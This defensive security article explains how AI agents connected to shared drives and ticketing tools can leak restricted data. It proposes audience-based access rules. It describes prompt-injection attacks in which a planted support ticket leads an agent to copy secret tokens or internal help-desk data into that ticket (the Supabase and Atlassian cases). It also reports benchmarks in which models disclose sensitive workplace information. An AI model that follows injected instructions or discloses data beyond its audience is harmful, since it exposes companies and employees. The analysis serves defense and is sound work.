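# Least-privilege access for AI agents that read shared drives and write to ticketing tools

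## How an agent that reads files and writes tickets can leak data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A company that wants an agent to help with support requests will usually connect it to a shared drive and a ticketing tool. The shared drive, such as Google Drive or SharePoint, stores files that many people use. The ticketing tool, such as Jira or ServiceNow, records requests and replies. The agent looks for an answer in the files and writes it into the ticket. Least-privilege access means giving the agent only the permissions this work needs. This is difficult because permission to read files and permission to write tickets can each look reasonable, but an agent with both can copy information from a file into a ticket that is visible to people who aren't allowed to open the file.

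A connector is software that lets an agent use an outside system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to a model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

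### Two permission lists and nothing between them

Each file on a shared drive has its own list of who may read it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls this an access control list, meaning a list of the principals authorized to access an object. A principal is any entity to which the system grants permissions. A ticketing tool instead typically sets the readers for a whole queue, adds the person who filed the ticket, and may let a commenter choose between an internal note and a reply that the requester can see. The audience of a file, ticket or comment is everyone who can read it, human or agent.

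Suppose an employee files a ticket asking why a supplier has stopped delivering. The agent searches the drive, finds a finance spreadsheet and requests it. The drive checks that the agent's credential is on the spreadsheet's access list and sends the contents, which enter the model's context as text, without the access list. The agent drafts a reply explaining that the company is three months behind on its payments and sends it to the ticketing tool. The tool checks that the credential may comment on this ticket and posts the reply. Everyone who can read the ticket can now see information that only finance was supposed to have. Both checks worked as designed, but neither compared who may read the spreadsheet with who can read the ticket.

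Surapani and colleagues use a similar case, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, as their example of a sequence in which no single step breaks a rule. They also point out that the receiving service often checks only who holds the credential. A credential's scope is the part of a system it can reach and the kinds of action it permits there. For a typical permission to read files, the scope doesn't specify who may receive the data or which documents are relevant.

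Long before language models, Denning (1976) observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access control mechanisms govern immediate access to an object and ignore the information paths that a set of access rights opens between objects.

### A rule for what may enter a ticket

Closing the gap takes a comparison that neither system makes. Write readers(f) for the set of people and agents who may read file f, and readers(t) for the audience of ticket t. Then:

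content of f may enter t only if readers(t) ⊆ readers(f)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The agent may put content from a file into a ticket only if everyone who can read the ticket already has the right to read the file.

For example, an invented company has 400 staff and 1,200 files on its shared drive. All staff can open 900 of the files, only the 40 people in finance can open another 250, and only the 8 people in HR can open the remaining 50. Nobody works in both departments. Sixty IT staff, none of them in finance or HR, read the ticket queue, and anyone who files a ticket can also read that ticket.

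A ticket from an ordinary employee, such as someone in sales, can be read by 61 people. All of them are among the 400 who can read the 900 open files, so the agent may include content from those files. None of them is in finance or HR, so the agent must keep the content of the 250 finance files and the 50 HR files out of the ticket. Those 300 files make up a quarter of the drive.

If someone in finance files the ticket, the count stays at 900 files passing and 300 failing, because the 60 IT staff still read the ticket, even though she can open the finance files herself. The count changes only if the ticket's audience changes. If the company opened a separate queue that only the 40 finance staff could read, the 250 finance files would pass there too, for a total of 1,150.

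A reply to an outside customer is the severe case. The customer is not on any unpublished file's access list, so only files the company has already published pass. Even the 900 files that any employee would call open fail, because they are open only to 400 people within the company.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule is a small version of one developed for military computing in the 1970s. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the model that Bell and La Padula developed at the Mitre Corporation. Under the model, no user may read material classified above their clearance ("no read up"), and no untrusted program may gain the right to alter anything classified below the level at which it is currently working ("no write down").

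The second requirement prevents a program from leaking secrets by writing them to a less secret place. Rushby quotes the original reasoning, which is that the model anticipates "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself", so a malicious program could put classified information in a container with a lower label. If an agent copied a secret into a ticket this way, every rule about who may open which container would still hold, but people not cleared for the secret could read it.

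In the invented company, though, finance and HR files are for different people, and neither group of files ranks above the other in secrecy. Denning's model handles this. It assigns every object a security class, defines which classes may flow into which, and requires that any two classes have a combined class for information that draws on both. Under her assumptions, the classes form a mathematical structure called a lattice. One of her examples is a system holding medical, financial and criminal records. Medical information may flow only into objects whose class includes "medical", and a mixture of medical and financial information may flow only into objects whose class includes both.

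Reader sets have the same structure turned upside down. The class of a file is the set of its readers, and a smaller set means a more restricted file. Information may flow from a file to a ticket when the ticket's readers are a subset of the file's. Information that draws on two files belongs only to people who may read both, which is the intersection of the two sets. Denning also gives the condition for a process that reads several objects and writes several others, and in terms of readers it becomes:

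readers(t₁) ∪ … ∪ readers(tₙ) ⊆ readers(f₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(fₘ)

Everyone who can read what the agent writes must be allowed to read everything the agent has read. A reply that draws on one finance file and one HR file therefore has no permitted readers, because nobody works in both departments. If the agent has standing permission to read all 1,200 files, and the company applies this rule to every file the agent may read, not just those it has opened, the agent may not write to any ticket that anyone reads. If the company removes the agent's access to the 300 restricted files, all 400 staff are allowed to read everything the agent can, so it can answer every internal ticket. Alternatively, the company can keep the permissions broad and check each write against the files the agent opened for it. Research systems such as CaMeL and FIDES attempt to do this automatically.

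Every file the agent has read should count as a possible source of its reply, even though the reply may have used only one. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) argues that information could flow from everything a program reads to everything it writes, and that anyone who doesn't know what the program does has to assume that it flows. It is hard to do better for language models. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that when several labelled pieces of data go into a model, the only assumption currently available is that the output carries all the labels.

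"Content" also has to include what readers can infer from a ticket, not just copied text. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program transfers a value, from implicit flows, in which the value determines what the program does. In her example, a program sets b to zero if a is zero. If b was nonzero beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. Tickets leak in the same way. Suppose an IT worker asks whether to renew a colleague's laptop lease, and the agent finds a resignation in an HR file and replies "no need to renew". The ticket contains no text from the HR file, but the IT team can infer that the colleague is leaving.

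One objection to the rule is that it forbids things companies do every day. If an employee asks whether finance has paid her expense claim, the answer is in a finance file, so the rule keeps it out of an ordinary ticket. Sandhu discusses similar cases, where information may pass from a high class to a low one only through a process that sanitizes it, and says that designers usually treat them as exceptions outside the lattice. That seems right here too. Someone in finance, or a program that returns only "paid" or "not paid", can release the answer. The company can use the rule to find where it needs such exceptions.

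The opposite objection is that the reader-set rule does not protect against aggregation. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent that combines records, tickets, messages and code changes may infer something commercially sensitive that no single source disclosed. In the invented company, an agent might combine a seating plan, a cancelled training order and a new list of project codes, and conclude in a ticket that a department is about to close. The rule would allow this because all three files are open to every employee. Any employee could have reached the same conclusion alone, but in practice nobody would have read those files side by side. Surapani and colleagues find that the literature suggests some directions but has no settled answer.

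### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent commonly gets its permissions in one of two ways. With a delegated identity, it acts with the permissions of the person it serves. With a service identity, it has its own account and permissions, separate from any user's. Companies have run service accounts for decades, but Surapani and colleagues stress that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, while an agent chooses its tools as it works and uses untrusted output in later decisions.

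The choice matters a lot for the invented company. For each arrangement, the table shows how many files an agent could read and how many of those would break the rule if their content reached a ticket, assuming the company has published none of its files.

| The agent acts with the permissions of | Files it can read | Of these, barred from an ordinary employee's ticket | Of these, barred from a reply to a customer |
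|---|---|---|---|
| an IT employee (delegated) | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| an HR employee (delegated) | 950 | 50 | 950 |
| a finance employee (delegated) | 1,150 | 250 | 1,150 |
| its own account, with the whole drive (service) | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 |

Delegated identity does well in the first row. An agent that works for an IT employee cannot put a restricted file into an internal ticket, because it cannot open one. But this protection works only because the employee happens to have no more access than the ticket's audience. If the agent works for someone in finance, 250 files are exposed, and if it answers a customer, every file it can read is exposed. Delegated identity limits the agent to what one person can read, while the rule depends on what the whole audience can read.

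A service identity with broad access also creates what is known as the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output destroyed the billing information.

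Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from both the user who invoked it and the company that installed it, and had no way to keep the two apart. A program is a confused deputy when someone without its high privileges causes it to use them. An agent with a service identity is in the same position whenever a sales employee's ticket causes it to open an HR file. The employee makes the request, the company grants the permission, and the drive receives only the agent's credential.

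According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that answers tickets from a list of standard replies cannot leak the contents of a shared drive, but connecting it to the drive makes it a hazard even if its code hasn't changed.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler would not need to use its own permissions to open a file the user had named. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to let it open only the files that the requester could open. This prevents the confused deputy problem but not the separate problem of leaking data to the other 60 readers of the ticket.

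Least privilege partly addresses both problems. It is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, which Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), quote as saying that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

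At the invented company, it would cut the ticket agent's service account from 1,200 files to 900. It would also let a finance employee with access to 1,150 files run her ticket agent with an ordinary employee's access, which covers 900. The military models already included this idea. Sandhu distinguishes a user, who is a human being, from a subject, which is a program running on that user's behalf, and describes a user with top-secret clearance who logs in at the secret level.

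Restricting access further gets difficult because the agent's job keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a small task, posting a comment on one issue in GitLab, a tool for software projects, to report that the work is done. The agent needs to reach that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written a policy that specific before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change while untrusted text is already in the agent's context.

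Even perfect least privilege would not prevent every leak, because some jobs require permission both to read sensitive data and to write output. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload its work. Access control can only grant or deny the key, and here it must grant it. The risk then depends on where the agent sends the key. Similarly, an agent that answers benefits questions for the HR team must read HR files and write replies. The only way to tell a good reply from a leak is to compare who is allowed to see the information with who will see the reply.

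### What sets a leak off

These permissions make a leak possible, and very often the agent's own mistake will trigger it, without any attacker. The agent may find a file that is relevant to a question and put its contents in a ticket, where people who aren't allowed to see that information can read it. A human doing the same job makes fewer errors of this kind. A finance employee who answers tickets by hand has the same two permissions as the agent, and her employer trusts her to keep payroll data out of the reply. The classical security models allowed for such trust. Bell and La Padula exempted "trusted" subjects from the rule against writing information to a lower security level, because those subjects could be relied on to put information only in suitably labelled containers.

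Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a language model is a poor candidate for the trust that this exemption requires. If a model correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%, and no one can prove in advance that the model will always enforce a policy. This argument is strongest where an attacker can keep trying. A company might reasonably accept a small rate of honest mistakes in low-stakes tickets. It would still want to know the rate, because even a small one would produce regular leaks from an agent that answers thousands of tickets.

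An attacker can get the agent to leak data through prompt injection, which means placing text in content the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In a ticketing tool, the text can arrive as a ticket. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this is hard to train away because agents are useful partly for their ability to adjust their task to what they read. For example, an agent summarizing one issue might notice that it depends on another and summarize both. The agent has then taken direction from the content, in a way the user welcomes. An attack differs in where the new direction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents can't reliably establish the source of an instruction.

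Prompt injection lets an outsider exploit the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment or for data to be sent elsewhere. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment or email service receives a valid credential and carries out the action, because it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

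In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a July 2025 post, the programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads content that may contain malicious instructions, and has some way to send data back to the attacker. Willison says that most such attacks depend on users combining several connectors, though a single connector sometimes provides all three.

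The invented company's agent meets all the conditions with just two systems, the shared drive and the ticketing tool. The drive holds the private data. The tickets are untrusted content, since any employee can file one, and so can customers if the company accepts their requests. The agent's replies to tickets can carry the data out. Tickets are unusually convenient for a thief because whoever files one can also read the reply, so a thief can use the same ticket to deliver the instruction and collect the data.

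Removing any one part of the trifecta stops the theft. The company could take away the agent's access to restricted files, keep it from reading tickets written by outsiders, or stop it from posting. Willison notes that setting a database connector to read-only stops the agent from sending data out through writes to that database. Any other way data can leave the agent, such as a web request or a message to another agent, needs its own check.

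The trifecta and the reader-set rule cover different risks. An agent that reads only tickets from trusted colleagues lacks one element of the trifecta but can still paste a finance file into the wrong ticket. The rule's main advantage is that it does not depend on anyone recognizing an attack, since detection of injected text is so unreliable. If an injected instruction leads the agent to quote an HR file in a sales employee's ticket, the audience comparison fails just as it would for an innocent mistake.

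Data can also leak after a proper reply, when another agent reads the ticket. Suppose the invented company has a second agent that reads the IT queue and posts a weekly digest to the portal of an outside repair firm. The first agent answers a sales employee using one of the 900 open files. All 61 human readers are entitled to see that file, so the reply is allowed. On Friday the second agent includes the reply in the digest, and the repair firm reads content from a staff-only file, even though neither agent had access to anything the company considers secret.

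Denning's model covers this case because it requires flows to be transitive: if information may pass from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to pass directly from A to C. If that direct flow is forbidden, one of the other two must be forbidden as well. Under the reader-set rule, a ticket's readers therefore include everyone who can read the output of an agent that reads the ticket. Once the repair firm counts as a reader of every ticket in the queue, the number of files that may go into a ticket drops from 900 to zero. A company can avoid this by blocking the digest agent's access to the replies, but only if it knows the agent is there. Surapani and colleagues describe how such knowledge is lost along a chain of agents. Each step may compress or drop the context, until the last tool receives a credential that identifies the running software but not the user who started the work.

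### When untrusted content steers the reply

The reader-set rule protects the secrecy of the files but not the correctness of the ticket, a property security researchers call integrity. Sandhu illustrates the difference with a payroll system, where confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary and integrity keeps the employee from changing their own.

If any of the 400 staff at the invented company can edit the page of password-reset instructions, someone could replace the support number with their own. When an employee files a ticket about resetting a password, the agent finds the page and replies with the false number on behalf of the IT department. The audience check passes because the page is open to all staff. No secret has leaked yet, but an employee who calls the number may give one away.

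An agent can leak data without any injected instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a model that resisted every command hidden in its data could still be influenced by that data, because it has to use the data to reason. The output of an agent that acts on what it reads must reflect what it reads. They conclude that separating instructions from data, if anyone achieves it, would remove many prompt injections but probably not the whole problem.

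Guarding against this means checking who could have edited a file or filed a ticket, rather than who can read it, and whether all of those people should be able to determine what the agent writes. If the agent is making a remark about the canteen menu, it is fine for 400 people to be able to edit the source. If its reply tells an employee where to send a password, or changes a ticket's priority or closes it, the company would want the answer to come from a page that only the IT team can edit.

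## Leaks without an attacker in shared workspaces

An agent can disclose confidential data by answering an ordinary question in a shared workspace. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, gives an example in its paper on AI agent identity and access, announced in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). A chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel where some members don't have the officer's access to salary data, so the agent may reveal salaries to them.

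*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes an agent that logs in with the CFO's credentials, which give it access to compensation data, board papers and HR systems. A junior analyst asks in a shared channel for the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent fetches budget spreadsheets, compensation plans and a schedule of executive salaries, and answers from them. It reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel, although the analyst asked only about the budget.

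### Every check passes

The same kind of leak can happen in a ticketing tool. Suppose a finance employee at the invented company connects the ticket agent to the shared drive through her own account. A sales employee then files a ticket asking about the pay budget.

| Step | In the chat channel | In the ticket queue | Check at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks | The analyst posts a question | The sales employee files a ticket | May this person post here? Yes |
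| The agent opens files | It uses the CFO's access | It uses the finance employee's access | May the account's owner open these files? Yes |
| The agent drafts an answer | It includes executive salaries | It includes figures from a finance file | None |
| The agent posts the answer | The answer goes to the channel | The answer becomes a comment | May the agent post here? Yes |
| People read it | All members of the channel | The sales employee and 60 IT staff | May these people read the channel or ticket? Yes |

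The readers do face a check, but it covers the channel or the ticket and not the files behind the answer.

Kolhe traces the gap to OAuth, the standard that lets an application use someone's account without their password. OAuth worked for two decades because applications returned data to the person who authorized access, but an agent in a shared channel returns it to a group. Tickets may be worse than chat in one respect, since an employee who files a ticket may not know who reads the queue or whether a customer will see the agent's comment.

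### How OpenAI's workspace agents get their access

OpenAI sells workspace agents, which an employee builds once and shares with colleagues in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two ways for such an agent to log in to an app like Google Drive or SharePoint. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent logs in as themselves, while an agent-owned account gives everyone the same shared connection. The builder can choose either for ChatGPT, but in Slack every app connection has to be shared.

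According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), which describes the product as of April 29, 2026, Slack can't pause a run so that the person who made the request can log in. An agent in Slack therefore generally relies on a shared connection or one that the builder configured.

Suppose a finance employee at the invented company builds an agent that searches the drive. When a sales employee runs it in ChatGPT with her own account, it can reach only the 900 files she can already open, and the answer appears in her own chat. The finance employee then adds the agent to a Slack channel and uses his own account for the shared connection. When the sales employee asks the same question there, the agent searches 1,150 files. It can give her material from 250 finance files that she can't open herself, and everyone else in the channel can read it too.

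Individual logins in Slack would stop people from borrowing someone else's access, but they wouldn't keep other channel members from seeing the data. If the finance employee asked the question himself, the answer would still go to the whole channel.

OpenAI's help page warns builders about this risk and recommends a service account instead of a personal one, with access to no more than the agent's job requires. It tells builders who do use a personal account to keep the agent in a trusted channel of company employees. Administrators can control who may publish agents with personal or shared connections. Many people may be able to query an agent in Slack. OpenAI says that users of Enterprise Grid, Slack's version for big organizations, can invoke any agent added to one of their Slack workspaces.

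A service account that could open only the 900 general files would prevent leaks between the invented company's employees. But the agent couldn't help the HR team with HR files, even in a private HR channel, because everyone who uses the agent shares one set of permissions. The company could build a separate agent for HR, but it would then have another account to maintain.

Two other controls can prevent some leaks. Actions that write to an app require human approval by default, though a builder can turn this off. A reviewer could catch a salary in a draft ticket comment if they knew who reads the ticket and where the figure came from. Builders can also constrain what an agent may request from an app. A constraint that lets the agent read only one document, such as a page of budget totals, would have prevented the CFO's leak. However, constraints don't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's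 example, a builder blocks email searches for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return an email containing it.

### How often models disclose workplace data

If the checks don't stop a leak, the model's discretion is the remaining safeguard. Kolhe cites four critical vulnerabilities from 2025, in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, but each requires an attacker, so they are poor evidence about leaks in ordinary use. Two groups of researchers measured such leaks in simulated offices in 2026.

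*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks in which an agent collects information for a user and sends it to the user's boss, a subordinate, a colleague in the same or another part of the organization, or an outsider. In each of the 125 tasks, the agent could search simulated email, chats, calendars and meeting records. A task normally included four items the recipient needed and four sensitive ones the recipient shouldn't get. The sensitive items included legal records, HR files and draft plans, and the simulator could mix them with harmless material in the same document, as happens in real meeting notes.

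DeepSeek-R1 disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% of tasks, the lowest rate among the models, compared with 27.8% for GPT-5 and 50.9% for Grok-3, the highest. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it conveyed only 53% of the essential items, against 93% for GPT-5 and 95% for Grok-3. Across models and types of recipient, conveying more tended to go with leaking more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40. Models leaked significantly more to a user's superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to people within the company.

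Users could make this worse without meaning to. Disclosures rose substantially when users told GPT-5 that the task was important and the answer should be thorough. When they also listed sources to look at without first removing the sensitive ones, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled, and the agent conveyed less of what the recipient needed. A company that tells its support agent to be as complete as possible may get the same result.

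Better models and better prompts didn't stop the leaks. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more of the essential items but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes miss the sensitive detail in a long document and so can't repeat it. Telling GPT-5 to consider whether each item suited the recipient reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 27.8% to 22.1%, but it also reduced the share of essential items conveyed from 93% to 85%.

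Those tasks each had a recipient to consider, whereas *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) studies group chats, where the model has to consider everyone at once. With N recipients and K private facts, the model has N × K pairs of person and fact to consider, and revealing one fact to one person who shouldn't know it is enough for a leak. The paper's 562 synthetic conversations take place in workplace teams of 20. The model speaks for one employee and has notes on that employee's earlier private conversations. At the end, a colleague asks it a work question, for instance about scheduling. The model could appropriately answer that the employee can't take on extra work this month, but adding that the reason is a chronic illness would be a leak.

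With no special privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of the conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. Five smaller open models leaked in 58% to 69%. Companies often choose small models to keep sensitive data on their own machines, but that choice may make this kind of leak more likely.

To find out whether the group setting mattered, Ruzzetti and colleagues ran similar tests in which the reply appeared to go only to the person asking. In both versions, they told the model who shouldn't receive the information. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14% of the one-to-one cases and 27% of the group cases, and six of the seven models leaked more in the group. On the full set of conversations, the strictest privacy instructions cut GPT-5.5's leak rate from 49% to 9%, but the share of its answers that used the employee's preferences fell from 82% to 66%.

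The researchers also asked the models simpler questions about the same chats, such as who was present and whether a fact was suitable for the group. Small Llama models often lost track of who was present. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly either misjudged what was suitable for the group or answered all the simpler questions correctly and leaked anyway. If that holds more widely, giving a model an accurate list of readers won't be enough to prevent leaks.

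These percentages don't predict how often a real help desk would leak, because both benchmarks put sensitive material in front of the model every time, used invented offices and relied on language models as judges. *MuPPET* also counts any disclosure of private information as a leak, since the employee never said what could be shared. If 2% of the invented company's tickets led its agent to open a restricted file, and it then leaked at GPT-5's rate of 27.8%, it would leak in five or six of every 1,000 tickets. Newer models may do better or worse. Neither group tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, which powers OpenAI's Dots, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never* (Keverenge, 2026).

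### Limiting retrieval to what every reader may see

Kolhe's remedy is audience-based authorization, which takes the decision away from the model. Before the agent retrieves anything, the system works out who will read the answer and lets the agent open only the files that all of them may open. If r₁ to rₙ are the readers, and files(r) is the set of files that reader r may open, the agent may use:

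files(r₁) ∩ files(r₂) ∩ … ∩ files(rₙ)

A file is in this intersection exactly when its access list includes every reader, so the result matches the reader-set rule for tickets, but the restriction applies before the agent reads anything. In the CFO's channel, the agent would receive a credential that couldn't open the salary schedule, so the salaries would never reach the model. This also prevents leaks by inference, since an agent can't hint at the contents of a file it never opened.

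Kolhe says the system needs an engine to compute the intersection, a service to issue credentials that match it, and regular maintenance of the underlying permissions. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells access-management software, and offers no measurements of how well the approach works.

Measurements exist for a related problem, in which an agent remembers something from one conversation and repeats it in another. OpenAI's workspace agents keep separate memories for each user in ChatGPT and each channel in Slack, according to the OpenAI overview. Dots carry context across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, as Keverenge describes, so the boundary between conversations can no longer stop information from leaking.

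*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes labelling each remembered item with the people present when the agent recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(m) is the audience of item m, the agent may use the item only if V ⊆ Aud(m). Adding people to a conversation therefore never lets the agent use more items. If V₁ ⊆ V₂ and an item is allowed for V₂, then V₁ ⊆ V₂ ⊆ Aud(m), so it is also allowed for V₁. When the system can't tell who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and uses only public items.

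*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to summaries. A summary that can't be split up is available only to those allowed to see all of its sources. In a test on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories, no forbidden item appeared in any of 200,000 contexts, where a context is the complete text given to the model for one call. Ordinary retrieval, which ignores the audience, put forbidden items in 82% of its contexts. The zero result is expected, because the rule guarantees it if the software identifies everyone correctly and applies the check wherever memory enters the context. A forged or mistaken identity would defeat this protection.

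The filter also made retrieval more useful. The share of relevant, permitted evidence among the top five items was 0.30 higher than with ordinary retrieval, because forbidden items no longer took up places that permitted ones could use. The advantage grew as Liu planted more similar facts about other people in the histories, up to eight, so the filter would probably help less in an archive with fewer such facts.

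### What the limit costs

That result covers only the evidence that the audience was entitled to see. The limit can also leave very little to be entitled to, as the invented company's channels show:

| Who can read the channel | Unpublished files the agent may use |
|---|---|
| The 40 finance staff | 1,150 |
| The 40 finance staff and one IT employee | 900 |
| All finance and HR staff | 900 |
| All 400 staff | 900 |
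| All 400 staff and one outside contractor | 0 |

If one IT employee is in the finance channel, the agent loses access to all 250 finance files. In a channel that finance and HR set up to discuss pay, the agent can't read either department's restricted files, which are presumably the ones the channel was set up to discuss. If a channel includes even one contractor, the agent can read only published material.

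When access follows departments, the number of readers matters less than who they are. The number matters a great deal when people have shared files one at a time for years. If each of 20 readers could open a random 90% of the files, only about 12% of the files would be open to all 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). This estimate is pessimistic because real permissions aren't random, and people in the same channel tend to have similar access.

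A check made before the agent answers also covers only the people who can read the channel at that moment, and someone who joins a month later can often scroll back. The company could count everyone who might join as a reader, which for an open channel means all 400 staff. If IT might later pass a ticket to a contractor, the agent could then use only published files in that ticket. Alternatively, the company could repeat the check whenever the audience changes and hide answers that no longer pass, but it would need a record of the files behind every answer.

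Labelled memory has the opposite problem when somebody new joins a conversation. Everything the agent recorded there earlier has an audience that excludes the newcomer, so the agent can't use it while they are present, even if they can read the old messages themselves. Liu accepts some overblocking of this kind. If Alice and Bob each told the agent the same fact in private, it still won't mention the fact when they are together, because working out that both already know it would require the system to interpret content and risk new leaks.

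For many questions, the agent can easily avoid giving a thin answer by replying to fewer people. If the CFO asks about salaries in a busy channel, the agent can answer in a private message, where the CFO is the only reader and the full files are available. It still has to be careful about what it posts in the channel, because a notice that it found three restricted files about a merger would reveal that a merger is under discussion. Liu's system avoids this in direct lookups by returning the same "not found" response whether an entry is missing or forbidden.

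The limit also works only if the access lists are correct. If someone has accidentally opened a salary file to all staff, the lists allow every employee to read it, and the agent may quote it to any of them. Before the agent was introduced, an employee would have had to come across the file to see its contents.

Useful and sensitive information often have the same readers, so a strict audience limit blocks both. This is its hardest drawback to avoid. In the *CI-Work* tasks, the agent searches a user's private data for things the recipient needs to know. If the recipient wasn't on the original emails, the limit would block the essential items along with the sensitive ones. In a *MuPPET* chat, it would keep out an illness that an employee had mentioned only in private, and also the request for lighter work from the same conversation. The models leaked sensitive information in these tests, but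 they also passed on useful information that employers want shared and the limit would block.

Somebody therefore has to be able to make exceptions. Liu allows explicit grants, each opening one item to one named audience. A summary based on that item doesn't inherit the grant, so a decision to share one figure can't spread to other documents. The drawback is that people have to keep making small decisions. The invented company's finance team could release the third-quarter pay budget to all staff with one grant, but would need another for the fourth quarter.

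## Data theft through support tickets in the Supabase and Atlassian demonstrations

An honest question led the CFO's agent to leak salaries, but an attacker can cause the same kind of leak on purpose by filing a support ticket. Two groups of security researchers demonstrated this in 2025, one with a Supabase database and the other with Atlassian's help-desk software. In both cases, an outsider's ticket contained an injected instruction. An employee's agent read the ticket, fetched data the outsider had no right to see and wrote it into the same ticket.

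### A coding agent with an unrestricted database account

Supabase provides databases to app developers. General Analysis, an AI security company, set up a Supabase database with one table for customers' support messages and another for secret tokens, which are credentials that let software log in to other services. The database used row-level security, which limits the rows of a table that each account may read. For example, it can let customers read only their own tickets.

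As Willison describes the demonstration, a developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP connector, using an account that is exempt from row-level security. One of the tickets, written by the attacker, contains an instruction. The agent follows it, reads the table of tokens and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

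The developer had asked for a list of tickets, which requires only permission to read the tickets. The agent could also read the tokens and add rows to the database, and the theft needed both permissions, so removing either would have stopped it. Removing access to the tokens is the better choice, because an agent that has already read a secret may find another way to send it out.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes the claim that the company's connector bypasses row-level security. It says the database enforced those rules throughout, but concedes that the agent operated with higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true because the rules didn't cover the agent's account. This matters for the remedy because there was no broken check to repair; someone had given the agent a more powerful account than it needed.

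According to Supabase, no security team would approve this arrangement, but many of its users don't have a security team. They build apps alone, largely by telling an AI what they want, and work on the live database instead of a test copy.

### An outsider's ticket in Jira Service Management

Atlassian released its own MCP connector in May 2025. It lets an agent summarize tickets, draft replies and do other work in Atlassian's products. One of these products, Jira Service Management, is a help-desk version of Jira that lets people outside a company file tickets through a web portal.

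The following month, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated an attack through such a portal in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They work for Cato Networks, which sells network security. An outsider files a ticket containing an injected instruction, and a support engineer later uses an agent to process the ticket. The agent follows the instruction with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data from Jira Service Management and writes it into the ticket. The outsider never connects to Atlassian's MCP connector and needs no account that can reach it. The researchers also used a web search to find many companies whose service portals an attacker could target.

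| | Supabase demonstration | Atlassian demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker could do | File a ticket and read the replies | File a ticket and read the replies |
| Whose permissions the agent used | A database account exempt from row-level security | The support engineer's |
| What entered the agent's context | A customer's ticket with an injected instruction | An outsider's ticket with an injected instruction |
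| What the agent read | A table of secret tokens | Internal help-desk data |
| Where it wrote the data | The attacker's ticket | The attacker's ticket |
| The permission to remove first | Reading the table of tokens | Reading anything beyond the ticket |

The Atlassian case is harder to blame on carelessness. The agent had only the support engineer's own permissions, which the engineer needed to read internal data and reply to customers. Delegated identity alone therefore couldn't prevent the theft.

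Taking away the agent's permission to write would also have stopped the attack, but then it couldn't reply to tickets, which is one reason companies want it. Limiting what it can read interferes less with some tasks. Suppose the invented company accepts tickets from customers, and an IT employee asks her agent to summarize one. With her permissions, the agent can open 900 files, none of which may go into a reply to a customer. An agent that could open only the ticket would have no files to leak, and its summary would be just as good.

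To draft a reply, however, the agent may need to look up how a colleague solved the same fault last month. The company could let the agent search more widely but post only internal notes, if its ticketing tool can grant that permission separately. An employee would then copy the useful part into the reply. This lets a person check what internal data reaches the customer, but the agent saves less time.

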